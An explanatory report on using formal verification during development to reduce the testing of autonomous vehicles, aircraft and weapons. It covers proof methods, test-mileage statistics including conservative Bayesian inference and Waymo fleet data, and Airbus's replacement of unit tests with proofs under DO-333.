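# Formal verification during development as a partial substitute for testing autonomous systems

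## Testing, proof and the proposal to exchange one for the other

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design, a program or a neural network has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Computer scientists laid its foundations in the 1960s and 1970s, and engineers have since applied it to processors, device drivers and aircraft software. A newer use is in autonomous vehicles, aircraft and weapons, which choose their own actions in surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance. Tests therefore cover only a small part of the situations these systems will meet. One proposal is to prove as much as possible during development and test less afterwards.

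A braking rule shows how a proof differs from a test. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at a speed of *v* metres per second, anywhere from 0 to 30, and its program starts to brake when the gap shrinks to 0.5*v* + *v*²/12 + 1 metres. A test team can run the car at a thousand speeds and record whether it stops in time. If it always does, the team still has to infer what happens at all the other speeds. A proof can cover the whole range by assuming that the brakes take effect within half a second and then slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. During the delay the car covers at most 0.5*v* metres. After that it needs at most *v*²/12 metres to stop, which is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. The two maximums add up to one metre less than the gap, so the car stops at least a metre short of the obstacle at every speed in the range.

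That conclusion depends on the two assumptions. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1.5 metres per second every second. The car would then need 315 metres to stop from top speed, but the rule allows only 91, so it would hit the obstacle even though the algebra is correct. A thousand test runs on a dry road would not have revealed the problem either, but one run on ice would have.

"The car stops at least a metre short" is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Engineers can try to prove that the system meets it. The half second and the braking strength are assumptions, conditions taken as given in the proof. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs.

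Test and evaluation means running a system in trials or simulation and judging the results. Military programmes divide it into developmental testing, which checks whether the system meets its requirements while the developers can still change it, and operational testing, which tries the system under the conditions of real use. Test results and proofs can both serve as evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

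A learned component is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. In the braking example, it might estimate the gap from camera images. Nobody has a formula for what an obstacle looks like in an image, so nobody can specify this part as precisely as the brakes. The braking proof assumes that the estimate is right.

### The main families of formal methods

Formal methods are mathematically based languages and tools for specifying, building and checking systems. Theorem proving is the closest of these to the algebra above. The user describes the system and its specification in mathematical logic and usually guides the argument. The prover then produces either a proof that the computer has checked step by step or an unproved goal, which the user must help it to prove or recognise as false. Because the prover manipulates symbols, it can cover infinitely many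 cases at once. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) describes how Mitsch and colleagues proved that a ground rover keeps its distance from both fixed and moving obstacles. They modelled the rover and its surroundings in a logic that handles program steps and continuous motion together, and the prover completed 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically. The remaining steps require skill, and the result is difficult to explain to people without a mathematical background.

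Model checking requires a model of the states a system can be in and the moves between them, and a property to check. Engineers usually write the property in temporal logic, a notation for what must always hold or must eventually happen. For the car, the property might be that whenever the gap falls below the threshold, the program enters its braking mode within two cycles. The tool explores every reachable state and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that ends in a violation. A counterexample might show that a sensor restart in a particular cycle sends the program back to cruising.

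The number of possible states makes exhaustive testing impractical. Four inputs with 3,000 possible values each give 81 trillion combinations, which would take more than 2,500 years to test at a thousand a second. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems in a Model Based Engineering Context* (Nolan, Fifarek and Hoffman, 2016), a briefing from the defence contractor Raytheon and the Air Force Research Laboratory, likewise states that even small systems have trillions of possible tests. Model checkers reduce the work by treating large groups of states together, but they still fail when the model grows too large. Model checking is nonetheless the most common formal method in robotics. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found model checking in 130 and theorem proving in 18. Only 31 applied any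 formal method to a robot with a learned component.

An abstract interpretation tool checks program code for general faults, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list, without requiring the user to write a specification for each program. It replaces exact values with ranges, follows the ranges along every path through the code, and reports either a proof of safety or a warning for each risky operation. Suppose the braking program stores speeds as whole centimetres per second and also estimates the time to a collision with a moving car ahead, by dividing the gap by the difference between the two speeds. A team that tests every third value from 3 to 3,000 behind a car doing 2,000 will never try equal speeds, so it will miss the division by zero that halts the program. The tool calculates that the difference lies between −2,000 and 1,000 and issues a warning because that range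 includes zero.

The tool may keep issuing the warning after the programmer has added a check for equal speeds, because a plain range cannot express "anything but zero". Such false alarms are a consequence of soundness, which means that the tool never reports a property as proved when it is false in the tool's model. In *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems*, Brat describes how NASA ran its analyser IKOS on control software for small aircraft. IKOS proved that all 200 memory accesses it checked in the AeroQuad quadcopter's code were safe. In an experimental F-15 controller containing a neural network, 20 of 292 checks ended in warnings, which Brat attributes to the matrix in which the program stores the network.

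In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied all three methods to the same dual-channel flight guidance system to illustrate the evidence each could contribute to certification.

### Proof of finished code and proof throughout development

A classic program proof begins with a finished program. The verifier states what must be true before the program runs and what must be true afterwards, then proves that the code leads from one to the other. Such a proof can succeed even when the program does the wrong thing. For example, a robot's route-planning software may implement its algorithm correctly while the algorithm fails to find a route.

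The broader proposal uses formal methods at every stage, starting with requirements. Nolan and colleagues quote a requirement that an avoidance function have "a level of redundancy equivalent to the primary flight control system", and ask what that means formally. If engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English that a tool can translate into logic, they can check whether one system can satisfy them all. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists this check among the contributions formal methods can make before anyone builds the system. The work can be useful even without a proof. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats questioning design assumptions as a purpose in its own right, since it reveals conflicting requirements while developers can still resolve them.

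In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component gets a contract at the architecture stage, and a tool checks that the guarantees of the parts together imply the guarantee of the whole. Brat describes a trial on a design model of a scaled-down transport aircraft, with 20 guidance requirements that NASA derived from those of the Boeing 737. The team verified ten directly and six by splitting them into smaller requirements. They verified one more by combining limited model checking with testing, and the last three concerned behaviour missing from the model. To prove that the aircraft could climb at a set rate, the team needed four smaller requirements and two assumptions that someone still has to test: that the sensors send correct signals, and that the control surfaces and engines carry out their commands.

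Code analysis comes next, and at integration engineers can then concentrate on whether the contracts are compatible and whether the physical parts meet them. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) argue in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* that a project team must choose its formal methods when it chooses its architecture, and that later changes to the architecture can invalidate arguments that rest on the proofs.

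### The US defence strategy and the IDA paper

Dissatisfaction with testing is much older than autonomous vehicles. Azaiez and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". *Technology Horizons*, an influential 2010 US Air Force report, stated that only fairly low levels of autonomy could be certified because suitable verification and validation methods were lacking.

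A working group drawn from the US military's research and test organisations turned that complaint into a programme, the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015). The group argued that full testing becomes infeasible as systems respond to more of their surroundings and choose among more actions. Other decision-makers make it worse, since they react to what the system does and so multiply the situations it can face. The strategy set five goals:

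1. Methods and tools for requirements, so that engineers can state them mathematically where possible, analyse them and trace them into the design.
2. Evidence-based design and implementation, with formal methods from the start and designs that are "correct by construction" where possible.
3. Cumulative evidence through research and development, developmental testing and operational testing. Teams would record and reuse the results of each simulation and trial, leaving fewer factors to vary in the final operational tests.
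4. Prediction and recovery at run time, for systems too complex to verify beforehand. A simpler mechanism would hold the system to behaviour that engineers have proved allowable.
5. Assurance arguments that later projects can reuse, built from the evidence that the other work produces.

The design goal explicitly includes exchanging proof for testing, since its stated purpose is "to reduce the current T&E burden". The working group would keep trials, but it wanted most test and evaluation to take place before the complete system is assembled, so that the last developmental and operational tests confirm existing evidence. It also assumed that no single method would be adequate.

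Tate and colleagues took up the strategy a year later at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the US government. They concluded that traditional developmental and operational testing will not generally be enough to show that autonomous systems are safe and effective. Their alternative resembles a driving licence, which permits certain activities under certain conditions. A reconnaissance drone might first be licensed for light winds over flat ground, then for stronger winds or for obstacles but not both together, and only later for general use. Formal methods during development are one of six activities they call for. The others include explicit safety requirements, a virtual test bed, monitoring in operation and periodic recertification of systems that learn.

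The fullest argument for proof is in the companion volume to Tate and colleagues, in an appendix by James Edmondson and Sagar Chaki. They write that traditional testing "cannot provide the required level of confidence", because the systems are far more complex than tests can explore. They also connect proofs to licences, since the conditions under which a program is proved correct map naturally onto restrictions on where and how it may operate. The braking proof, for instance, would support a licence for roads with enough grip and speeds up to 30 metres per second. But Edmondson and Chaki also call proof time-intensive and in many cases intractable, even for small autonomous systems. The weakness of testing is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not show that proof can supply it. The IDA authors also count test results among the evidence a licence needs.

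### Three separate claims

Arguments for replacing some testing with proof often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that proof finds errors earlier, that it replaces particular tests, and that it reduces the total number of trials before release.

The case for finding errors earlier usually rests on figures for where faults enter software and where engineers catch them. Brat says that 80 to 90 per cent of faults enter between requirements and code, and that testing catches 96 per cent. Nolan and colleagues attribute 70 per cent to the earliest stages, where engineers find just 3.5 per cent, and estimate that removing a fault at the end costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it at the start. They cite a 1981 textbook, a 2002 government report and a 2004 textbook, so the numbers describe conventional software of some decades ago. The numbers also measure how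 late engineers find faults, but not how many a proof would have caught. NASA's study of rounding in the method that aircraft use to encode their broadcast positions is more direct evidence that formal analysis finds real errors. It found problems in the method itself, although a standard for the method already existed.

Proof can replace a test when both check the same thing. The thousand dry-road runs and the algebra both check whether the rule leaves enough room to stop, and once a proof covers the program as well as the formula, the runs add little on that point. For the same reason, a unit proof, which shows that one function meets its contract for all permitted inputs, can replace unit tests, which try the function on chosen inputs. The run on ice checks whether the brakes are as strong as the proof assumes, which no analysis of the program can establish. Brat accordingly says that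 NASA's goal is "not to eliminate testing" but to let developers get through it quickly, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise treats formal verification as a complement to testing.

Reducing the total number of trials is a much stronger claim. The 2015 strategy predicted substantial savings in test resources and cost but offered no measured case. Moving tests earlier does not by itself reduce their number, and Tate and colleagues expect developmental testing to continue even after a system enters service. If the case for release depends on a low accident rate over many miles, dropping a thousand runs of one braking rule may barely change the mileage required. Writing a proof can even add trials if the team has to state an assumption about the road that nobody has yet measured.

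## How much testing a safety claim needs, and how much a proof can save

How many miles a release needs depends on how rare the accident is that the developer has to rule out. Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability *p* of a fatal accident in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *n* grows. Once that chance has fallen to 5 per cent, a clean record counts strongly against a rate of *p* or worse, because such a vehicle would very probably have killed someone by then. A developer who wants confidence *C* sets the chance equal to 1 − *C* and solves for *n*:

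*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95 per cent confidence, the numerator is ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, the denominator is very close to −*p*, so the test length is about 3/*p*.

The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used that rate in their 2016 study *Driving to Safety*. Under the formula, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death just to show that they are no worse than human drivers. They pointed out that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent better, with some deaths along the way, takes about 5 billion miles by RAND's method, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues,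 2020).

Aircraft face a much stricter limit. For any single failure condition that could destroy the aircraft, regulators use a guide of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains this number. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and none should occur in the life of the fleet, each condition can have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The formula then requires 3 billion failure-free hours for a single condition, 300 times the hours the whole fleet will ever fly.

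Two papers from 1993 concluded that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets the strictest reliability targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, showed that models which extrapolate from a falling failure rate also need excessive testing. It added that running several separately written versions of a program side by side helps only if the versions fail independently, which no feasible experiment can confirm at such low failure rates. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees a thousand hours without a failure, should give only even odds that the next thousand will be free of failures too. Littlewood and Strigini also found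 that combining tests with other kinds of evidence raised the level of reliability that engineers could demonstrate, but not enough to reach the strictest targets.

All these calculations assume that *p* stays the same. A new software version may have a different *p*, so strictly speaking the count of miles restarts at zero. A developer can argue that an update was too small to matter, but the evidence from the old miles is only as strong as that argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every software version needs some testing on the road.

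### What fleets have driven by late 2026

A large road fleet can now drive 275 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its safety data, and in late October *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported that the total had passed 300 million. The forecasting firm FutureSearch puts the fleet's pace at 6 million driverless miles a week by 24 November. At that pace, the fleet would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in 46 weeks.

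The total does not complete their test, however, because fatal crashes occurred during those miles. The law firm Reyes Law counted three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026, and found nothing to establish that a Waymo car caused a death. The national death rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so a like-for-like test has to count all three crashes. Under the classical calculation, a fleet must drive about 711 million miles before three or fewer fatal crashes would be surprising at the human rate. The comparison is rough because the national figure counts a death once even if two vehicles collided, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars.

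Testing a safety claim takes far fewer miles when the accidents it covers are more frequent. Waymo compares its cars with a human benchmark of 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, and calculates that they had 55 fewer such crashes, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about three crashes, for which the classical test requires only about 37 million miles. The fleet has driven seven times that distance. Kalra and Paddock's objection therefore no longer applies to serious injuries in a fleet of this size, and it will stop applying to deaths within a year or two if the record stays as it is.

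But these tests cover a fleet's history across many software versions. Waymo treats the mileage as a check on past performance and uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough before it goes into service. If a version stayed on the road for eight weeks at the present pace, it would collect 48 million miles. If no one died, that would support a claim that the death rate is at most 6.2 per 100 million miles, which is nearly six times the human rate.

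The miles also come from particular places. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo notes that the cities in its data get no appreciable snow. The icy road in the braking example therefore remains almost untested, however many more miles the cars drive in these cities.

Smaller fleets have still driven only about as far as the whole industry had some years ago. Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this included miles under human supervision. Ten million miles without a death would support a claim of at most 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 27 times the human rate.

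For aircraft, larger fleets make little difference. A fleet a hundred times the size of Rushby's example would still fly only a third of the required hours in its lifetime, and it would fly them after certification.

Weapons are also difficult to test because each trial may require an expensive round and a test range. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon picks a wrong target in fewer than one engagement in a hundred takes 299 trials without an error, and showing that it does so in fewer than one in a thousand takes 2,995. The formula assumes that the next engagement will resemble the trials, but an enemy will try to make it different. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) warns that accuracy on past test data can inspire too much confidence for this reason, especially in systems meant for contested environments.

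### How a proof shortens the test

A proof gives the developer a reason to trust the vehicle before the first mile. Let θ be the probability, judged from the proof and any other evidence, that the vehicle has no dangerous fault. A vehicle without such a fault passes a test of any length. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, belongs to vehicles that do have one. A cautious assessor supposes that these vehicles have the death rate that a test is least likely to expose, which is a rate just above the acceptable limit *p*₀. Anything much worse would soon reveal itself. A vehicle at the limit survives *n* miles with probability (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the probability that the rate is at most *p*₀ after *n* failure-free miles is at least

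θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ)

If θ is 0.9 and the limit is the human death rate, a vehicle at the limit has a 47 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. After a test of that length with no deaths, the doubt of 0.1 shrinks to 0.047 and the 0.9 stays the same. Dividing 0.9 by the new total of 0.947 gives the required confidence of 0.95. The proof cuts the test to a quarter of its classical length. The table gives the test length for other values of θ, also at 95 per cent confidence.

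| θ before testing | Fatality-free miles, human death rate | Failure-free hours, 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 472 million | 5.1 billion |
| 0.5 | 270 million | 2.9 billion |
| 0.8 | 143 million | 1.6 billion |
| 0.9 | 69 million | 750 million |
| 0.95 | none | none |
| Classical test, no θ | 275 million | 3.0 billion |

A proof that leaves the assessor 50% confident in the safety claim saves almost no test miles, and below about 49% the cautious calculation requires more miles than the classical one. Large savings require high confidence. At 95%, no testing is needed because the assessor already has the required confidence.

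In aviation, testing adds so little confidence that the proof has to supply nearly all of it. Ten million failure-free hours, the lifetime of Rushby's fleet, would raise the probability from 94.95 to 95 per cent. Testing adds only slightly more for a small road fleet, where 10 million miles without a death would raise it from 94.5 to 95 per cent. The same miles would take an assessor who started at 90 per cent only to 91.

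This way of reasoning is called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior distribution, a probability for every possible failure rate before testing. Few assessors could defend one in detail, yet when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape. In the conservative method, assessors state only what they can defend, such as "90 per cent confident that the target is met", and then find the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo developed the method for software that may contain no faults at all. Zhao and colleagues extended it to autonomous vehicles and to tests in which some failures occur.

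Their figures of 69 million miles for θ = 0.9 and 476 million for θ = 0.1 agree closely with the table. The second is slightly higher than the table's because they do not assume that any vehicle is perfect. Their θ is the probability that the vehicle has met an engineering target, which in their example is being a hundred times safer than human drivers. This is a more realistic belief about a car, but it means the method can never support a claim that the car is safer than the target, however many miles it drives without a death.

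The method also works for modest claims. For a farm or factory vehicle that must fail less than once in a thousand miles, Zhao and colleagues find that a strong prior belief reduces the required testing to less than 1,000 miles. The classical formula requires about 3,000 miles, which a developer could also feasibly drive.

### Two meanings of 95 per cent

The 69 million and the 275 million miles both come with "95 per cent confidence", but the phrase means something different in each case. In the classical calculation, it means that a vehicle whose rate was above the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. In the Bayesian calculation, it means there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is within the limit, given the record and what the assessor believed beforehand.

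Suppose 1,000 vehicle designs each undergo the full 275 million miles. A hundred of them have no dangerous fault, and the other 900 have a death rate just above the limit. All of the hundred pass, and so do 5 per cent of the 900, which is 45. Only 69 per cent of the 145 designs that pass are safe enough, even though each has passed at 95 per cent classical confidence. If 900 of the designs had been free of dangerous faults from the start, more than 99 per cent of those that passed would be safe enough. The classical formula leaves out the share of designs that start without dangerous faults. The assessor can therefore use it without estimating θ, but cannot get from it the probability that a particular vehicle is safe, which a regulator is likely to want.

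A strong prior belief can also make the test longer. In the simple model, a single death caused by the vehicle's design reduces θ to zero, because a vehicle without a dangerous fault could not have caused it. The version that Zhao and colleagues use allows for rare deaths, but with θ = 0.9 it still requires about 1.6 billion miles after one death to show that the car is no worse than human drivers, compared with 69 million after none. A classical calculation requires about 435 million after one death. The conservative method requires more because it allows for the possibility that cars which meet the target hardly ever kill anyone, in which case a death is strong evidence that this car has missed it. For a fleet with 43 deaths and a target 20 per cent below the human rate, Zhao and colleagues calculate 79 billion miles, against RAND's 5 billion. They argue that the difference is in the interest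 of public safety, because their method removes optimistic assumptions hidden in the priors of other methods.

The saving of 200 million miles is thus available only to a developer whose fleet has had no deaths, and Waymo's has had three. A developer could exclude crashes in which another driver was at fault, but would then also have to exclude them from the human rate, which would lower *p*₀ and lengthen the test again.

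### Carrying miles over to a new version

A proof can also help the old version's miles count as evidence for a new version. Zhao and colleagues introduce a second probability, φ, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and θ was 0.9. If φ is exactly 1, all those miles count and the new version needs no more. If φ is 0.99, it needs another 19 million. If φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed starting from zero.

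In that last result, the developer must drive further despite having more evidence than before, because the prior belief was about the old version. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence is zero no matter how far either version has driven.

Formal methods might well justify a high φ, because comparing two versions of a program is a narrower task than proving that a vehicle is safe. A proof that an update leaves the braking function unchanged would be a good reason to set φ near 1 for faults in that function. Such a proof would not help with a retrained neural network, whose behaviour can change on any input.

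A recent Waymo recall gives some idea of how far to trust an update without such a proof. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, describes the December 2025 software recall, which was meant to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes a Waymo car doing so in Austin on 12 January 2026. The update may have reduced the number of violations, but it did not remove the fault. An assessor who had set φ by assuming that the fault was gone would have been too confident.

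### Probability of perfection

Rushby approaches the same problem from the side of certification. Regulators express the tolerable risk as a failure rate, but most of the work they require on software, such as reviews and traceable requirements, is about correctness. It is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. The answer that Rushby adopts from earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others is to ask how probable it is that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it operates. Perfect software never fails, so

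P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

A proof can reduce the first factor, and testing can reduce the second. Rushby contrasts two industries that each rely on only one of these methods. Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect and typically ask for tests showing that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. That takes 2,995 failure-free demands at 95 per cent confidence. If they accepted that good development had brought the probability of imperfection below one in ten, the tests would only have to show fewer than one failure in a hundred demands, which takes 299 failure-free demands.

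Aircraft regulators do the reverse and assume that imperfect software will fail. The development process must then provide all the assurance, by making the probability of imperfection about one in a billion. Rushby doubts that it does. He estimates a failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse from incidents involving recent aircraft software. He thinks the extensive testing of whole aircraft, for which developers take no formal credit, plausibly accounts for a factor of a thousand in that rate. That leaves a probability of imperfection of about one in ten thousand. By this estimate, tests that the official argument leaves out account for much of the good record of even the strictest process for conventional software.

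### Who can justify θ

Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating θ from history, by taking similar systems that developers had proved free of safety faults and finding what fraction turned out to be so after long use. They would then lower the figure somewhat out of prudence. This is the right kind of evidence, but the original formula applies again, with systems in place of miles. To be 95 per cent confident that at least nine in ten such systems are free of dangerous faults, an assessor needs 29 of them with no exceptions. For θ = 0.95 the number is 59. Each must also have operated long enough for a fault to appear, which on the road means hundreds of millions of miles. Autonomous vehicles have no such history, so for now θ is largely a matter of expert judgement.

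The result is very sensitive to that judgement. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 cuts the required testing by 69 million miles, yet no expert can reliably tell those two values apart. The developer pays for the testing, so it also has an incentive to prefer the higher value.

A proof that covers only part of the vehicle makes the problem worse. The vehicle is free of dangerous faults only if every part is, so θ for the whole can never exceed θ for the weakest part. Suppose that a proof raises confidence in the planning and braking software from 0.9 to 0.99, and that faults elsewhere are independent of faults there. The number of miles it saves depends on how far the assessor trusts the rest:

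| Probability that the rest has no dangerous fault | Miles needed before the proof | Miles needed after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 million | none |
| 0.9 | 137 million | 77 million |
| 0.6 | 255 million | 235 million |
| 0.1 | 482 million | 473 million |

The proof is equally good in every row, but the testing it saves depends on the rest of the vehicle. It removes the whole test if the rest is beyond doubt, and about 2 per cent of it if the rest is probably faulty. A car that finds obstacles with a neural network belongs near the bottom of the table, because such a network is certain to misread some images, sometimes dangerously. For the car as a whole, θ makes sense only in the version that concerns a target rate, and a proof about braking gives little evidence about whether perception meets such a target.

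Even for the proved part, θ is lower than the strength of the mathematics suggests, because the proof depends on assumptions and on a specification that may be wrong. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software trace back to faulty requirements and none to programming errors, so a proof that the code meets its requirements would not have prevented them. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which happened after Rushby wrote, fit this pattern. In both, a flight-control function designed to act on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down because that sensor's reading was wrong.

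The most promising way around the weakest part is to verify a part that can compensate for failures in the others. Zhao and colleagues get their θ of 0.9 by assuming that simple safety systems without machine learning back up the learned ones, for instance by stopping the car safely. Littlewood and Rushby analysed this arrangement for a monitor that might be perfect, and showed that the combined failure rate is at most the main system's failure rate multiplied by the monitor's chance of being imperfect. If the main system has a dangerous failure once in a million miles and the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the combined rate is at most one in 100 million miles, slightly better than human drivers. Showing that the main system meets its rate of one in a million takes only 3 million miles of testing, about a ninetieth of Kalra and Paddock's distance.

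This result depends on the monitor recognising the danger, and on a public road that may require the same kind of learned perception that made the main system hard to prove. The combined rate also averages over the assessor's uncertainty about the monitor. There is a 99 per cent chance that the monitor catches every dangerous failure and a 1 per cent chance that it may catch none. If it catches none, a fleet driving 6 million miles a week could have six fatal accidents in a week.

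## Conventional software in which proof has replaced tests

Airbus replaced unit tests with proofs for parts of its critical flight software, beginning with the A380 airliner. The builders of the driverless Paris metro line 14 used proofs to replace both unit tests and integration tests, which check that separately written parts work together. None of these programs contains a learned component, so engineers could state precisely what each part had to do.

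### Airbus's unit proof

Civil aircraft software has to meet the DO-178 standard, whose current version, DO-178C, appeared in 2011. Developers turn the requirements for an aircraft system into high-level requirements for the software, and those into low-level requirements for individual functions. They then write the source code and compile it into the program that the aircraft's computer runs. At every step they must show that the result meets the requirements it came from.

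Airbus traditionally wrote its low-level requirements in informal pseudo-code. Testers interpreted them, chose inputs for each function, worked out the expected outputs by hand and ran the function on its target computer. Other engineers then reviewed the tests. This work grew with the size of the programs. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, puts verification at about 70 per cent of Airbus's software development costs.

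Unit proof has been in industrial use at Airbus since 2002, according to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe three steps:

1. During detailed design, an engineer writes a contract for each function in mathematical logic.
2. An engineer writes the function in the programming language C.
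3. A proof tool tries to prove that the function meets its contract. The engineer compares the flow of data that the tool finds in the code with the flow planned in the design, and then examines anything the tool could not prove.

Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues publish a real example from a driver for direct memory access (DMA), in which a separate circuit moves data in and out of memory while the processor does other work. The rest of the program calls the function to find out whether a transfer has finished. The circuit reports its condition in a 32-bit status register. One bit is on while a transfer is running, and another comes on if a programming error has prevented the transfer. The contract has one general requirement and three cases:

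- The function always reads the status register exactly once.
- If the busy bit is on, it returns BUSY.
- If the busy bit is off and the error bit is on, it returns ERROR.
- If both bits are off, it returns OK.

The C function copies the register into a variable and sets its answer to OK. It changes the answer to BUSY if the busy bit is on, and otherwise to ERROR if the error bit is on.

The proof tool starts from what the contract requires at the end of the function and works backwards to what must be true at the beginning. It then shows that this is true for all of the register's roughly 4.3 billion possible values. It needs no human help for this function. A tester could cover the three cases with four inputs, one for each combination of the two bits, but would have to assume what the proof establishes, that the other 30 bits make no difference.

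The requirement to read the register once prevents a subtler fault. Suppose the function read the register first for the error bit and then again for the busy bit. The first reading might show no error because the transfer was still running. If an error then stopped the transfer, the second reading would show the circuit idle, and the function would return OK for a transfer that had failed. A test that held the register at one value would miss this fault, but the proof tool would reject the code because it reads the register twice.

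The proof would also fail if a programmer tested the wrong bit. The design numbers the bits from the most significant end, so the busy bit, number 29, has the value 4. A programmer who counted from the other end would test a bit that the hardware does not use. But if the designer had copied the wrong bit number from the hardware manual, the contract and the code would contain the same mistake and the proof would succeed. Running the driver on the real circuit could reveal the error.

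### What unit proof leaves to other checks

The proof covers the C source, but the aircraft runs compiled code. Unit tests covered both because testers ran the compiled program. Airbus therefore analyses the compiled code separately to check that the compiler preserved the properties proved in the source. Its newer process uses CompCert, a compiler with its own proof of correctness. *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), an announcement by CompCert's vendor, AbsInt, reports that developers of a computer for ATR's regional aircraft can now claim certification credit for using the compiler. Certification credit is a regulator's acceptance that a piece of evidence meets a required objective.

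The unit proofs also assume that arithmetic does not overflow and that pointers, which hold memory addresses, are valid. Airbus checks these assumptions with Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool that can analyse a complete program. Souyris and colleagues report that it analysed 500,000 lines of control software with almost no false alarms, after its developers specialised it for that family of programs.

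Because each proof covers a single function, it cannot show that functions work together. When the function calls another, the tool replaces the called function with a simplified stand-in. Souyris and colleagues warn that unit proof misses errors in which one function misinterprets what another provides. In the DMA driver, 0 means OK and 1 means BUSY. A designer who thought that 0 meant "not finished" could write a contract for the calling function that made it wait after every successful transfer. Both functions would meet their contracts, but the program would stop working.

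Airbus has kept its integration tests, which can catch such errors. It still writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it has no formal statement against which to prove the assembled program. The tests also check timing and hardware behaviour. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris explain in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (2006) that when the company introduced unit proof on the A380, it changed only the design phase and the checks on individual functions.

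### How the aviation standard accepts a proof

When Airbus began using unit proof, the standard in force, DO-178B, was written around testing, so the company had to get the certification authorities to agree to proof as an alternative method. Its successor, DO-178C, came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which explicitly allows proof to replace some tests. According to Military Embedded Systems, the supplement documents the A380 proofs as an example.

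Structural coverage measures which parts of the code the tests have exercised. If no test of the DMA function used a busy register, the measurement would show that the line returning BUSY had never run. The developers would then have to find out whether they had missed a test, missed a requirement or written code that nobody needed. A proof does not run the code, so there is no coverage to measure. DO-333 therefore replaces the measurement with four activities, and the right-hand column below applies them to the DMA function.

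| Activity | What developers must show | In the DMA function |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has a proof, and every assumption in the proof is known and justified | The tool proves the single reading and all three cases; engineers justify the assumed register layout |
| Complete | The requirements give an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output | The three cases cover every combination of the two bits and do not overlap |
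| Dataflow | The code contains no unintended link between an input and an output | The answer depends only on the status register |
| Extraneous | The program contains no code without a requirement | A reviewer looks for lines that can never run |

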